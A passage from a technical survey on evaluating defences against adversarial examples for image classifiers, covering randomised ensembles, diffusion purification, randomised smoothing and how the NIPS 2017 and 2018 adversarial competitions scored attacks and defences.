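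| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Share of correct answers that survive attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random shift added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Boundary moved to fit the shift | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Same, with a majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

They measure robustness by the third column. The random shift raises it from 82.2% to 85.7%, but each change that restores clean accuracy removes some of that gain, until none is left. They prove that robustness always falls as invariance rises in this setting, and they observed the same drop when they trained real image classifiers on transformed images.

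The last column is the product of the two before it. This is the usual robust accuracy, and the defence never improves it. The apparent gain in the third column comes from leaving out inputs that the defence misclassifies without any attack. Reporting robustness only on correctly classified images can therefore make a loss look like an improvement.

### Randomised ensembles

An attack that averages over the random draws can also fail when it computes the average exactly. A randomised ensemble contains a few classifiers and picks one at random for each input. In 2020, Pinot and colleagues proposed a way to train such ensembles and measured robust accuracy about 15 points above that of a single adversarially trained model. Their PGD attack could compute the average loss without sampling because there were so few classifiers.

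Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed why PGD on the average gradient can miss adversarial examples. Suppose an ensemble picks classifier A or B with equal probability, and an image has two pixels, both at 0.9. A is right as long as the first pixel is above 0, and B is right as long as the second is. The attacker may move the image by an L2 distance of 1. Lowering the first pixel by 1 fools A, so the ensemble fails half the time. But the average gradient points equally towards both boundaries, so PGD lowers each pixel by 0.71 and fools neither classifier.

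Running PGD for longer would not help, because the average loss is higher at the point PGD finds than at the point that fools A. If the pixel values serve as logits, the average cross-entropy is about 0.60 at the first point and 0.54 at the second. The loss is therefore not consistent, in the sense described earlier.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack on ensembles searches for input changes that fool individual members. On CIFAR-10, with five kinds of network, it lowered the robust accuracy of two-model ensembles below that of a single adversarially trained model. Using EOT therefore does not guarantee a strong attack, particularly when the defence's options differ greatly.

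### Ensemble everything everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed the "ensemble everything everywhere" defence in 2024. It makes several copies of an image at different resolutions, adds noise and other random changes, and combines predictions from several layers of one network. Its combining rule, CrossMax, subtracts each layer's and each class's largest score, then uses the third-highest resulting score for each class. Attacking the defence without a budget produced images that people could recognise as the target class, which many researchers regard as a sign of true robustness.

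Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first checked the original evaluation by retraining the model's last layer so that every test image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found one for only 60% of the images, so it was too weak to support the claim of robustness.

They then strengthened the attack step by step, on 100 images with a budget of 8/255, and ran each version ten times:

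| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same, computed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Same, with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Same, with more draws, more steps and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average during the attack, so the randomness was only part of the problem. In a separate test, using more draws per step helped up to about 100 draws and made no consistent difference after that.

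Zhang and colleagues also attacked images that the defence had misclassified before the attack. Testers usually skip these to save time. But a randomised defence may classify a skipped image correctly on the next run, and the image would then count as robust although nobody had attacked it.

The first version of their report contained a serious error. The attack ran in several stages, and each new stage measured the budget from the previous stage's output, so the final changes were up to ten times larger than allowed. Fort found the mistake. For the corrected version, they saved the altered images to disk and checked them with a separate program.

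### Diffusion-based purification

A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses such a model to clean images before classification. It mixes the image with noise,

x_noisy = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

then removes the noise step by step and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. A smaller α means more noise. The claim was that the noise drowns out the attacker's changes and the diffusion model then produces a natural image, which the classifier can label correctly. Neither model needs adversarial training.

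The amount of noise is a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. *DiffAttack* (2023) found that a short diffusion process is vulnerable, partly because an attacker can compute its gradients more easily, while a long one loses too much detail and lowers clean accuracy.

Attacking DiffPure properly means computing a gradient through every step. Storing all the intermediate values for this takes too much memory, so early evaluations often used approximations. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned whether attacks designed for adversarially trained models were the best test of purifiers. *ADBM* (2024) also judged the existing adaptive tests insufficient. It used PGD with full gradients and many draws, and saved memory by recomputing intermediate values instead of storing them all.

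Kassis and colleagues found faults in all the earlier programs that worked this way. In some, rounding made the steps in the backward pass differ from those in the forward pass. Others left out part of the gradient or used too few draws. Kassis and colleagues corrected the faults and ran AutoAttack for 100 steps on 256 CIFAR-10 images, with a budget of 8/255. GDMP in the table is a variant of DiffPure that uses the original image to guide noise removal.

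| Defence | Gradient | Accuracy, any of 10 wrong | Accuracy, majority of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | BPDA | 32.8% | 72.3% |
| DiffPure | Full | 17.2% | 39.5% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 27.7% | 53.5% |
| GDMP | Full | 7.0% | 16.8% |

One could describe DiffPure as either 72% or 17% robust from this table. Better gradients account for about 33 points of the difference, and the counting rule accounts for the other 22. The rule also affects clean accuracy, but much less. DiffPure's clean accuracy was 89.1% when any wrong answer counted as a failure and 91.0% with a majority vote.

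With voting, DiffPure's robust accuracy is 39.5%, close to the 44.0% that Mądry's adversarially trained classifier keeps under AutoAttack. The DiffPure figure comes from only 256 images and has a standard error of about 3 points, so the two may be equally robust. DiffPure has somewhat higher clean accuracy, but it must run purification ten times for each answer.

A newer purifier, MimicDiffusion, generates its output entirely from noise and uses the input only as guidance. Its original paper reported 92.7% robust accuracy for one classifier. According to Kassis and colleagues, that evaluation did not compute gradients through the guidance, which is the only path from the input to the answer. With the correct gradients, accuracy was 25.8% under a majority vote over 128 runs, and 2.7% if a single wrong run counted as a failure.

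They also wrote an attack that spreads its changes smoothly over neighbouring pixels, which makes them harder for added noise to hide. It reduced DiffPure to 3.1% and GDMP to 0.4%, even with a majority vote over 128 runs. The attack uses a learned measure to limit how different the images look, and has no ℓ∞ budget. The results are good evidence that purification fails against changes people would hardly notice, but they do not refute a claim about ℓ∞ changes of 8/255.

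Researchers also dispute the original explanation of why purification works. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested purifiers against attackers who knew the random values, and concluded that purification relies on randomness to evade attacks and does little to remove the adversarial changes. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) likewise found that purification rarely restores the original image and more often smooths the changes. The paper also explains why BPDA did so badly in the table above. The identity function is a fair substitute for JPEG compression or blurring, but diffusion purifiers alter even clean images considerably.

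*TARO* (2026) confirms that a newer version of DiffPure has 0.0% accuracy under the smooth attack, and reports that its own new purifier is substantially more robust. Given what happened to MimicDiffusion, that claim needs confirmation from outside attackers. As of 2026, the evidence supports only modest ℓ∞ robustness for the standard purifiers, and only when the prediction is decided by a vote over several runs.

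### Randomness against query attacks

Some defences use randomness only against attackers who send queries and see the resulting probabilities. Such an attacker compares the answers for two similar images to learn which change helped. Noise added to the input or output can hide the difference. Averaging several answers reduces the noise but uses more queries, so the result of a test depends on how many queries the attacker may send. With a limit of 1,000 queries and ten per image, the attacker can examine only 100 altered images.

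Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, compare several random defences with their own deterministic defence, which changes the returned probabilities to point the attacker in a wrong direction but keeps the predicted label. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 queries and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, Square Attack succeeded on 99.4% of images without a defence. The success rate fell to 80.5% with noise in the input, 64.1% with noise in the logits, 47.3% with random scaling of the logits and 30.7% with the deterministic defence.

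They then tried two modified versions of Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet images. One averages ten answers, and the other, Pendulum, reverses direction when progress stalls. Against random scaling, averaging succeeded on 36.2% of images and Pendulum on 23.6%. Against their own defence, the figures were 24.0% and 30.1%. They took the higher figure for each defence as its worst case and concluded that theirs was stronger.

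This comparison is more demanding than testing with Square Attack alone, but it still favours the new defence because neither attack was written for it. Averaging cannot help against a deterministic defence, which returns the same answer ten times, and Pendulum comes from the paper that proposed random scaling. Counting image by image could have put the attacker's success against the new defence anywhere from 30.1% to 54.2%.

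Because the defence never changes the predicted label, every adversarial example for the original classifier still works. The defence does not affect attackers who use only the labels or who transfer examples from another model. The results are evidence that attacks based on probabilities need more queries, not that the classifier is more robust against white-box attacks.

### Randomised smoothing

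In randomised smoothing, the randomness supports a mathematical proof. The defence adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with an ordinary network, and returns the most common label. Cohen and colleagues published the best-known version in 2019. If the network gives the winning label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is more than one half, no change with an L2 size below

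R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the winner. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability p.

The formula comes from the worst possible network with a given p. In that network, the boundary between the winning label and the rest is flat and lies at distance R from the image. Moving the image straight towards the boundary by a distance r reduces the winner's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which is one half when r = R. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. Any other network with the same p is at least as safe, so the proof doesn't depend on the network's internals.

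Nobody can classify all the noisy copies, so the tester estimates p from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit. The tester chooses a probability of error, such as 0.001, that the true p is below this limit. If all n copies in the sample get the same label, the lower limit is 0.001 to the power 1/n. With σ = 0.25, this gives:

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower limit for p | Certified L2 radius |
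|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |

Certifying a large radius therefore requires many copies, even for an image the network never misclassifies. A larger σ also increases the radius for a given p, but it makes the images harder to classify, which lowers p.

The certificate for one image guarantees, except with probability 0.001, that the label stays the same for every change smaller than R, but the label may still be wrong. To get a lower bound on robust accuracy, testers count the images with the correct label and a radius at least as large as the budget. This chance of error applies to each image separately, so an average of up to ten in 10,000 certificates could be false.

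The proof applies to the vote over all possible noisy copies, which is the kind of averaged classifier that Hill and colleagues recommend evaluating. A deployed system votes over a finite sample, so it can give a wrong answer by chance. Lucas and colleagues found that repeated tries lowered its accuracy for this reason. The defence can reduce these errors by declining to answer when the vote is close.

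The guarantee also depends on how distance is measured. On CIFAR-10, changing every number in an image by ε gives an L2 distance of about 55ε, so a guarantee within an L2 radius of 0.32 covers all ℓ∞ changes only up to about 1.5/255. It does not extend to the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

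## Scoring a table of attacks and defences: the NIPS 2017 competition

A competition tests many defences against many attacks at once, and its organisers have to turn the resulting table into a ranking. The best-documented example is the 2017 competition in which random resizing and padding came second. Google Brain organised it for NIPS, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. Kurakin and colleagues explain that it was held because researchers who test their own defence also choose the attacks, whereas in a competition independent teams write the attacks and want them to work. They consider a competition less conclusive than a mathematical proof but much closer to a real attack than a designer's own tests.

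### The procedure

The competition had three tracks. In the non-targeted track, teams submitted programs that altered images to fool an unknown classifier. In the targeted track, the programs had to make the classifier output a specific wrong label, which the organisers chose for each image. In the defence track, teams submitted classifiers.

Teams had 1,000 images for development and could enter three trial rounds. For the final round, the organisers used 5,000 secret images that had never appeared in a public dataset. They labelled these with existing ImageNet classifiers and checked the labels by hand. The final round went as follows:

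1. The organisers split the images into 50 batches of 100. For each batch, they drew an ℓ∞ budget at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 on the 0–255 scale.
2. They ran every attack on every batch and told it the budget. Targeted attacks also received the target labels.
3. They clipped the results to the budget.
4. They ran every defence on every altered image.
5. They computed the scores.

Each program had 500 seconds per batch, or five seconds per image. *CAAD 2018* (2018), a paper by entrants to a later competition, reports that this limit included start-up time and that the programs ran on a Tesla K80 graphics processor. The final round had 107 defences and 156 attacks, so it required 107 × 156 × 50 = 834,600 runs of a defence on a batch. If each run had taken the full 500 seconds, the organisers' 100 machines would have needed 48 days.

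The limit also restricted the attackers. Four of the five best non-targeted attacks typically took between 421 and 497 seconds per batch, so their designers had little time for more steps. Real attackers can spend longer than five seconds on an image, so the defences might have done worse against them.

Because the budget varied, a score doesn't give the accuracy at any one budget. A defence with accuracies of 99%, 97%, 94% and 90% at the four budgets would score about 95%, but an attacker allowed the largest change would succeed 10% of the time rather than 5%. Entries could still be compared fairly because every attack had the same budget for the same batch.

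Attack programs could not query the defences, so they could only make transfer attacks. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, point out that such general-purpose attacks are much easier to resist than attacks made for one particular model. However, attackers could download many of the networks that a defence could use, because they were public. The attacks that came first, second and fourth in the non-targeted track all used the same four public networks, along with others. A defence that consisted of one of these four networks and nothing else therefore faced something close to a white-box attack.

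Sangxia Huang, whose attacks came second in both attack tracks, measured the difference this makes. With a budget of 16/255, his non-targeted attack fooled a network with ensemble adversarial training 87% of the time when that network was among those he attacked directly. It fooled two other such networks, which he had held back for testing, 63% and 58% of the time.

### The scoring formulas

A defence earned one point for each altered image it classified correctly. A non-targeted attack earned one point each time a defence misclassified one of its images, and a targeted attack earned one only if the defence gave the target label. The organisers added up the points and divided by the largest possible total:

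Defence score of d = (1 / |A|N) · Σ over a in A, Σ over k of [ d(a(x_k)) = y_k ]

Non-targeted attack score of a = (1 / |D|N) · Σ over d in D, Σ over k of [ d(a(x_k)) ≠ y_k ]

Here N is the number of images, x_k is image k and y_k is its correct label. The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. A and D are the sets of attacks and defences that count towards their opponents' scores, with sizes |A| and |D|. For a targeted attack, the condition in brackets is that the defence's answer equals the target label. A includes both targeted and non-targeted attacks, so both affected the defence scores.

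A defence that failed to label an image in time received no point, just as for a wrong label. If the attacker had also earned a point for this, attackers could have gained by making images that crash classifiers, so the organisers scored attacks only against defences that had labelled every image. Likewise, they scored defences only against attacks that had produced every image. An attack that failed on one batch lost at most 2% of its possible points, but it no longer affected any defence's score.

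After the competition, the organisers also computed a worst-attack score for each defence, though they did not use it for the ranking:

Worst-attack score of d = (1 / N) · min over a in A of Σ over k of [ d(a(x_k)) = y_k ]

The minimum stands outside the sum over images, so the formula picks one attack and applies it to all 5,000 images. Moving the minimum inside the sum gives the per-image worst case:

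Per-image worst case of d = (1 / N) · Σ over k of min over a in A of [ d(a(x_k)) = y_k ]

This is the per-image counting described earlier. The organisers did not publish this figure.

### The momentum attack

TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, won all three tracks. Its attacks added momentum to iterative FGSM. The aim was to keep the strength of an iterative attack without the poor transfer that Xie and colleagues had relied on for their defence. Momentum steadies the direction of the steps by adding up the gradients from earlier ones:

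gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) / ‖ ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) ‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The double bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute values. The team had noticed that the size of the gradients varied a lot between steps, so they divided by this sum to give each step's gradient equal weight. The factor μ sets how much of the earlier total carries over. TSAIL used μ = 1, so g is the sum of all the scaled gradients so far.

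Suppose the scaled gradients for one pixel in three successive steps are 0.4, −0.1 and 0.3. Ordinary iterative FGSM moves the pixel up, down and up, so it ends one step above its starting value. With momentum, the running totals are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6, so the pixel moves up three times. A brief reversal in the gradient, which may be specific to the networks under attack, does not cancel an earlier step.

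For the non-targeted track, the team took ten steps of size ε/10. The team attacked eight networks at once by averaging their logits, as *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) describes. The attack fooled the defences 78.2% of the time, compared with 34.6% for plain FGSM, the best of the organisers' baseline attacks.

The team's targeted attack reached the target label 40.2% of the time. The team had seen no targeted examples transfer to other networks in its own tests, so it attacked several public networks that it expected defenders to use. The 40.2% success rate suggests that many entries relied on those networks.

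### The results

The published table gives both scores for the top five defences, the best baseline and the defence with the highest worst-attack score. The last column ranks these seven entries by their worst-attack scores.

| Official rank | Team | Average score | Worst-attack score | Order by worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% | 5 |
| 2 | iyswim (resizing and padding) | 92.4% | 25.2% | 4 |
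| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% | 3 |
| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% | 2 |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% | 6 |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% | 1 |
| 56 | Best baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% | 7 |

Ranking by worst attack reverses the order of the top four. Moraes's defence, officially 24th, comes first, and no other entry in the competition had a higher worst-attack score. The ranks of the other six among all 107 defences are unknown because the table omits the remaining 100 defences.

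TSAIL's defence lost 4.7% of its possible points, the equivalent of 6.8 attacks fooling it on every image. The most effective attack against it accounts for 0.88 of the 6.8. Any attack that reduced its accuracy to 50% or below accounts for at least 0.5, so there can have been at most 12 of them. The defence was very accurate against nearly all the entries but failed badly against at least one.

The resizing-and-padding entry was built on the best baseline, a public network with ensemble adversarial training. Its modifications raised the average score by 15 points and the worst-attack score by 23. Attackers could download the network but did not know about the random resizing and padding, so the gain may have come partly from their not having prepared for these changes.

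For the non-targeted attacks, the organisers published a similar score, the share of images on which the attack fooled the defence that resisted it best:

| Official rank | Attack | Average score | Score against the hardest defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 78.2% | 13.6% |
| 2 | Sangxia Huang | 77.7% | 34.1% |
| 3 | Stanford & Sun | 77.4% | 27.2% |
| 4 | iwiwi | 76.9% | 13.5% |
| 5 | toshi_k | 75.6% | 33.2% |
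| 44 | FGSM baseline | 34.6% | 1.7% |

Huang's attack was almost as good as TSAIL's on average and far better against its hardest opponent. One participant re-scored the results with a method resembling PageRank, which ranks web pages by their links and gives more weight to links from highly ranked pages. Akiba reports in *NIPS'17 Adversarial Learning Competition* that this method put his team, iwiwi, in first place instead, a sign that the team's attack was especially effective against the top defences. The attack used a neural network trained in advance to turn each image directly into an adversarial one. It took 76 seconds per batch, and Akiba suspected that its unusual design made it harder to defend against.

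The average score, the score against the hardest defence and the PageRank-style score each put a different team first. The average scores of the top four attacks differ by only 1.3 percentage points, so their order is especially sensitive to the scoring rule.

### How many entries counted

The organisers do not say how many programs they left out because of crashes, but their tables contain enough information to work it out. They list both raw scores, which are numbers of points, and the scores after division. TSAIL's defence had 691,044 points and a score of 0.953164. The largest possible total was therefore

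691,044 / 0.953164 = 725,000

The largest possible total for a defence was 725,000 points. With 5,000 images, that means 725,000 / 5,000 = 145 attacks. TSAIL's non-targeted attack had 410,363 points and a score of 0.781644, so the largest possible total for an attack was 410,363 / 0.781644 ≈ 525,000, which means 105 defences. The other published rows give the same totals.

Eleven of the 156 attacks and two of the 107 defences therefore had no effect on their opponents' scores. This hardly affects the averages, but a worst-attack score could be far too high if one of the eleven was a strong attack that happened to fail on a single batch.

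The calculation doesn't show how many of the eleven were targeted attacks. There were originally 65 targeted attacks, so between 54 and 65 of the 145 that counted were targeted, or 37% to 45%.

### Three scoring rules on small tables

Suppose a defence classifies four images, and each of two attacks fools it on a different half:

| Image | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
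| 2 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 3 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 4 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The average and worst-attack scores are both 50%, but the per-image worst case is 0% because an attacker who can choose the attack for each image always succeeds.

Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, uses a similar example to argue for per-image counting, which he calls attack bundling. The gap can be much larger. If each of 100 attacks fools the defence on a different hundredth of the images, the average and worst-attack scores are both 99%, but the per-image worst case is 0%. The per-image worst case is never higher than the worst-attack score, which is never higher than the average.

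Carlini and colleagues, who also recommend per-image counting, note that accuracy under the worst single attack is usually very close to the per-image figure. For the five models in the AutoAttack table earlier, the strongest single attack left less than two percentage points more accuracy than all four attacks together. The competition's 145 attacks were more varied, and the size of the gap can't be determined from the published scores. Moraes's per-image figure could be anywhere from 0% to 53.6%.

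The average and the worst-attack score can disagree about which of two defences is better. Here defences A and B face four attacks, and then the same attacks with a copy of attack 4 in place of attack 3:

| Defence | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 | Average | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 95% | 95% | 10% | 73.75% | 10% |
| B | 70% | 70% | 65% | 60% | 66.25% | 60% |
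| A, with the copy | 95% | 95% | 10% | 10% | 52.5% | 10% |
| B, with the copy | 70% | 70% | 60% | 60% | 65% | 60% |

With the original attacks, A has the higher average score and B has the higher worst-attack score. After the replacement, B leads on both. A's average has fallen by more than 21 points, even though neither defence has changed and the copy is no stronger than the attack it duplicates.

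Even the worst-attack ranking could be wrong about A and B. If attacks 1 to 3 fool A only on images where attack 4 also fools it, A's per-image worst-case accuracy is 10%. B's errors under the original four attacks add up to 135% of the images, so they could cover every image, which would make B's per-image worst-case accuracy 0%. The accuracies for each attack are not enough to rule this out, so organisers should publish the results for each image.

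The three rules also assume different attackers. The average describes an attacker who picks an entry at random. The worst-attack score describes one who uses a single entry that happens to be the most effective against this defence. The per-image worst case describes one who knows which entry works on each image. A white-box attacker can find this out by trying every entry on a private copy of the defence, and an attacker with query access can try them on the defence itself. An attacker with neither, as in this competition, can't check. Goodfellow suggests that such an attacker could choose the version of each image that fools the largest number of the attacker's own networks, but that won't always be the best choice.

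For a transfer-only threat model, the per-image worst case may therefore overstate what any real attacker could achieve. It is still the best of the three for judging whether adversarial examples exist within the budget.

### What the average rewarded

A defence's average score depends on which attacks other teams entered. The plain FGSM baseline ranked 44th in the non-targeted track, so about half of the 91 attacks there were weaker than a one-step attack from 2014. In the targeted track, the best baseline ranked 24th out of 65. A defence could earn most of its points by resisting weak attacks, and each weak attack counted as much as TSAIL's or Huang's.

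Targeted attacks also raised the averages. Kurakin and colleagues describe them as much weaker than non-targeted attacks, and each scored zero against its hardest defence. A targeted attack could still lower a defence's score by causing a wrong label other than its target, but it wasn't designed to. Suppose a defence has 80% accuracy against every non-targeted attack and 98% against every targeted one. If 54 to 65 of the 145 attacks were targeted, its score would be between 86.7% and 88.1%, far above its accuracy against the non-targeted attacks.

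Teams that guessed which attacks would be common had an advantage. The winning defence cleaned images with a network trained on 14 kinds of attack. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) describes most of these as iterative attacks on several networks at once, much like the leading entries in the attack tracks. Training on likely attacks is sensible preparation for a competition, but it doesn't show how well the defence would work against a new kind of attack.

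Copies of an attack affect the real scores as they do in the toy table. TSAIL's lead over Moraes, summed over the 145 attacks, was 1,181 percentage points of accuracy. One attack reduced TSAIL's defence to 11.8% accuracy, while Moraes's kept at least 53.6% against every attack. Each extra copy of that attack from other teams would therefore have cut TSAIL's lead by at least 41.7 points, and Moraes would have overtaken TSAIL after at most 29 copies.

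In *A critique of the DeepSec Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, Carlini (2019) objects to averaging altogether. DeepSec, a system for comparing attacks and defences, ranked defences by their average accuracy over many attacks with different distance measures. Carlini points out that its scores correspond to an attacker who picks a threat model at random and then an attack at random, which no real attacker would do. One defence had the highest average on CIFAR-10, although published attacks had already shown that it was less robust than Mądry's adversarial training under every distance measure.

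Carlini's objection applies to the 2017 competition too, though less strongly. All of its attacks used the same distance, and its organisers published worst-attack scores alongside the averages. They also avoided a mistake Carlini found in DeepSec's comparison of attacks. DeepSec computed an attack's success rate only from images that had fooled the undefended model. One attack had a success rate of 39%, with about 52 successes from 134 images. A stronger attack looked worse at 16.3%, although it had 163 successes from 1,000 images. The competition divided every entry's points by the same total, so this could not happen.

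### The case for averaging

An average is stable, since one more attack could have changed a defence's average in the competition by at most 0.7 percentage points. The same attack could have cut a worst-attack score to zero. The most successful attack on TSAIL's defence fooled it on 88% of the images but lowered its average by only about 0.6 points. This insensitivity is a fault in a measure of security, but it helps organisers who have to award prizes because it limits the damage from a single faulty entry. If a bug had let one attack exceed its budget, for example, that attack could have decided all the worst-attack scores. The organisers clipped the images to prevent this error, but other errors can be harder to foresee.

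Stability also makes it harder for a team to harm a rival. Several teams entered both attacks and defences, and a team that guessed how a competing defence worked could have written an attack specifically for it. Under worst-attack scoring, one such attack might have ruined the rival's result. Such attacks belong in a security evaluation, but here they would have given an unearned advantage to rivals nobody had targeted.

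Chance also biases the minimum of many measurements downwards. Suppose a defence has a true accuracy of 90% against each of 145 attacks, and the organisers test it on 100 images. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of three points, and if the errors are independent, the lowest of the 145 figures will typically be about 82%. With 5,000 images, as in the competition, it would be about 89%, so this bias can explain very little of the gap between TSAIL's 95.3% and 11.8%. It could matter when defences have similar scores or the test set is small. Attack results can also vary from run to run. When Carlini ran DeepSec's version of FGSM 16 times, its success rate had a standard deviation of 6.8 points.

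Average scores can rank entries that tie on their worst-case scores. Every targeted attack scored zero against its hardest defence, so ranking the attacks by worst-case score would have produced a 65-way tie. Defences would tie in the same way if one attack broke them all.

The ranking of defences with close averages is not completely stable either. The defences in fourth and fifth place were 0.14 points apart. One more attack would have reversed their order if the fifth-placed defence had scored 20 points higher against it than the fourth.

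Organisers can report more than one figure. *MultiRobustBench* (2023), a benchmark that tests defences against many types of change, reports average and worst-case performance separately. Some of the 16 defences it tested had both high clean accuracy and a high average, but good worst-case performance seemed to come with somewhat lower clean accuracy. The averages alone would not have shown this trade-off.

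### Scores that ignore copies

Some scoring methods use the whole table but give the same scores when someone adds a copy of an entry. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, list this as a requirement for any good evaluation method and note that a plain average fails it. They propose Nash averaging, which treats the table as a game. One player picks a defence and wants high accuracy, and the other picks an attack and wants low accuracy. Each player sets the probabilities of their own choices, and at equilibrium neither can do better by changing them. Each defence's score is its average accuracy under the attacker's equilibrium probabilities.

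For the original table of defences A and B, the attacker always picks attack 4, because it does the most damage to both defences, and the defender responds with B. Nash averaging gives A 10% and B 60%. If someone adds a copy of attack 4, the attacker splits the probability between the two copies and the scores stay the same. Adding more weak attacks like attack 1 doesn't change the scores either, since the attacker would never use them.

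In this example, Nash averaging gives the same result as worst-attack scoring, but the two methods can differ. Worst-attack scoring tests each defence against the attack that hurts it most, while Nash averaging tests all the defences against the same mixture of attacks. Nash averaging may therefore not penalise a defence for an unusual weakness if the attack that exploits it is useless against the other strong defences. This makes it a doubtful replacement for the worst-attack score when the aim is to find out whether a particular defence is secure.

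*Deviation Ratings* (2025) proposes a more general method of this kind. Its main stated benefit is that evaluators can include every entry instead of selecting the data, because near-duplicates don't distort the result. That would suit an open competition, where many attacks share the same public networks and differ only in their settings.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) raises two objections to Nash averaging. It may base its scores on a few tasks and ignore the rest of the data, as it did with attacks 1 to 3 above. A method that ignores copies also offers no way to give important tasks more weight. If most real attackers use the same downloaded program, a defender may reasonably want it to count for more. But the number of teams that enter a program is a poor measure of how often attackers use it, so organisers who want such weights should set them openly before the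 entries arrive.

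## Setting the rules when attackers can adapt

In the 2017 competition, attackers could not try their programs on the defences they would face. Later organisers let attackers learn from the defences, which makes a contest a better test of security but harder to run. Organisers have to decide what attackers may see, who moves last, what counts as a failure and how to combine the results, and each of these decisions can change who wins.

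### What attackers may see

For NIPS 2018, Brendel and colleagues organised the Adversarial Vision Challenge, in which attack programs could query the defences. For each image, an attack could send a defence up to 1,000 inputs of its choice, and the defence returned only its predicted label for each, without probabilities. The contest kept the three tracks of the previous year and used Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 pixel photographs in 200 classes.

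Brendel and colleagues chose this arrangement as a compromise between two contests that some of them had already run, the 2017 competition and the Robust Vision Benchmark. In the benchmark, an ongoing test that began in August 2017, attacks received both gradients and confidence scores. This access is useful for studying robustness, but real systems seldom provide this much information, and a defence can easily mask both. Attacks that need only labels are harder to block, because a classifier has to return a label to be useful.

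The limit of 1,000 queries still favours the defender. A Tiny ImageNet picture has 12,288 numbers, so an attack that varied one number per query could test fewer than a tenth of them.

The rules also required a classifier to always give the same answer to the same input, so the organisers didn't have to score varying answers. This also removed an easy way to win, because many label-only attacks follow the boundary between two labels, and random noise shifts that boundary from one query to the next. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) shows how easily attacks can fail against a deliberately worthless defence. The defence added noise to the image, which stopped a label-only attack, and rounded its probabilities to 0 or 1, which stopped an attack that estimated gradients from them.

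The ban ruled out defences like random resizing and padding. Designers could still use noise if they fixed it in advance, as the organisers did in one of their baseline models.

A classifier also had to label each image without using information from earlier ones. Otherwise, a defence could have stored each original image and given the same label to every slightly altered copy, which would have defeated many attacks without improving the classifier. But a real service can keep records of its users' requests, so the rule also excluded a defence that may be available in practice.

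### Scoring by the smallest change

The 2018 contest had no perturbation budget. Each attack looked for the smallest change, measured by L2 distance, that made a defence answer wrongly. The defence's score was

Score of d = median over k of [ min over a in A₅ of ‖ a(x_k, d) − x_k ‖₂ ]

Here a(x_k, d) is the altered version of image k that attack a made for defence d, and A₅ is the set of the five best attacks. A high score is good for a defence. For an attack, a low score is good:

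Score of a = median over k and over d in D₅ of ‖ a(x_k, d) − x_k ‖₂

D₅ is the set of the five best defences. Suppose two attacks find these distances for one defence on five images:

| Image | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 20 (failed) | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Median | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

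Each attack alone has a median of 3.0, but the defence scores only 2.5 because the score uses the smallest successful change from any attack on each image. This is a form of per-image worst case based on the size of the change instead of right and wrong answers. An attacker with an L2 budget of 2.5 and a choice of attacks could therefore fool the defence on at least half of the images.

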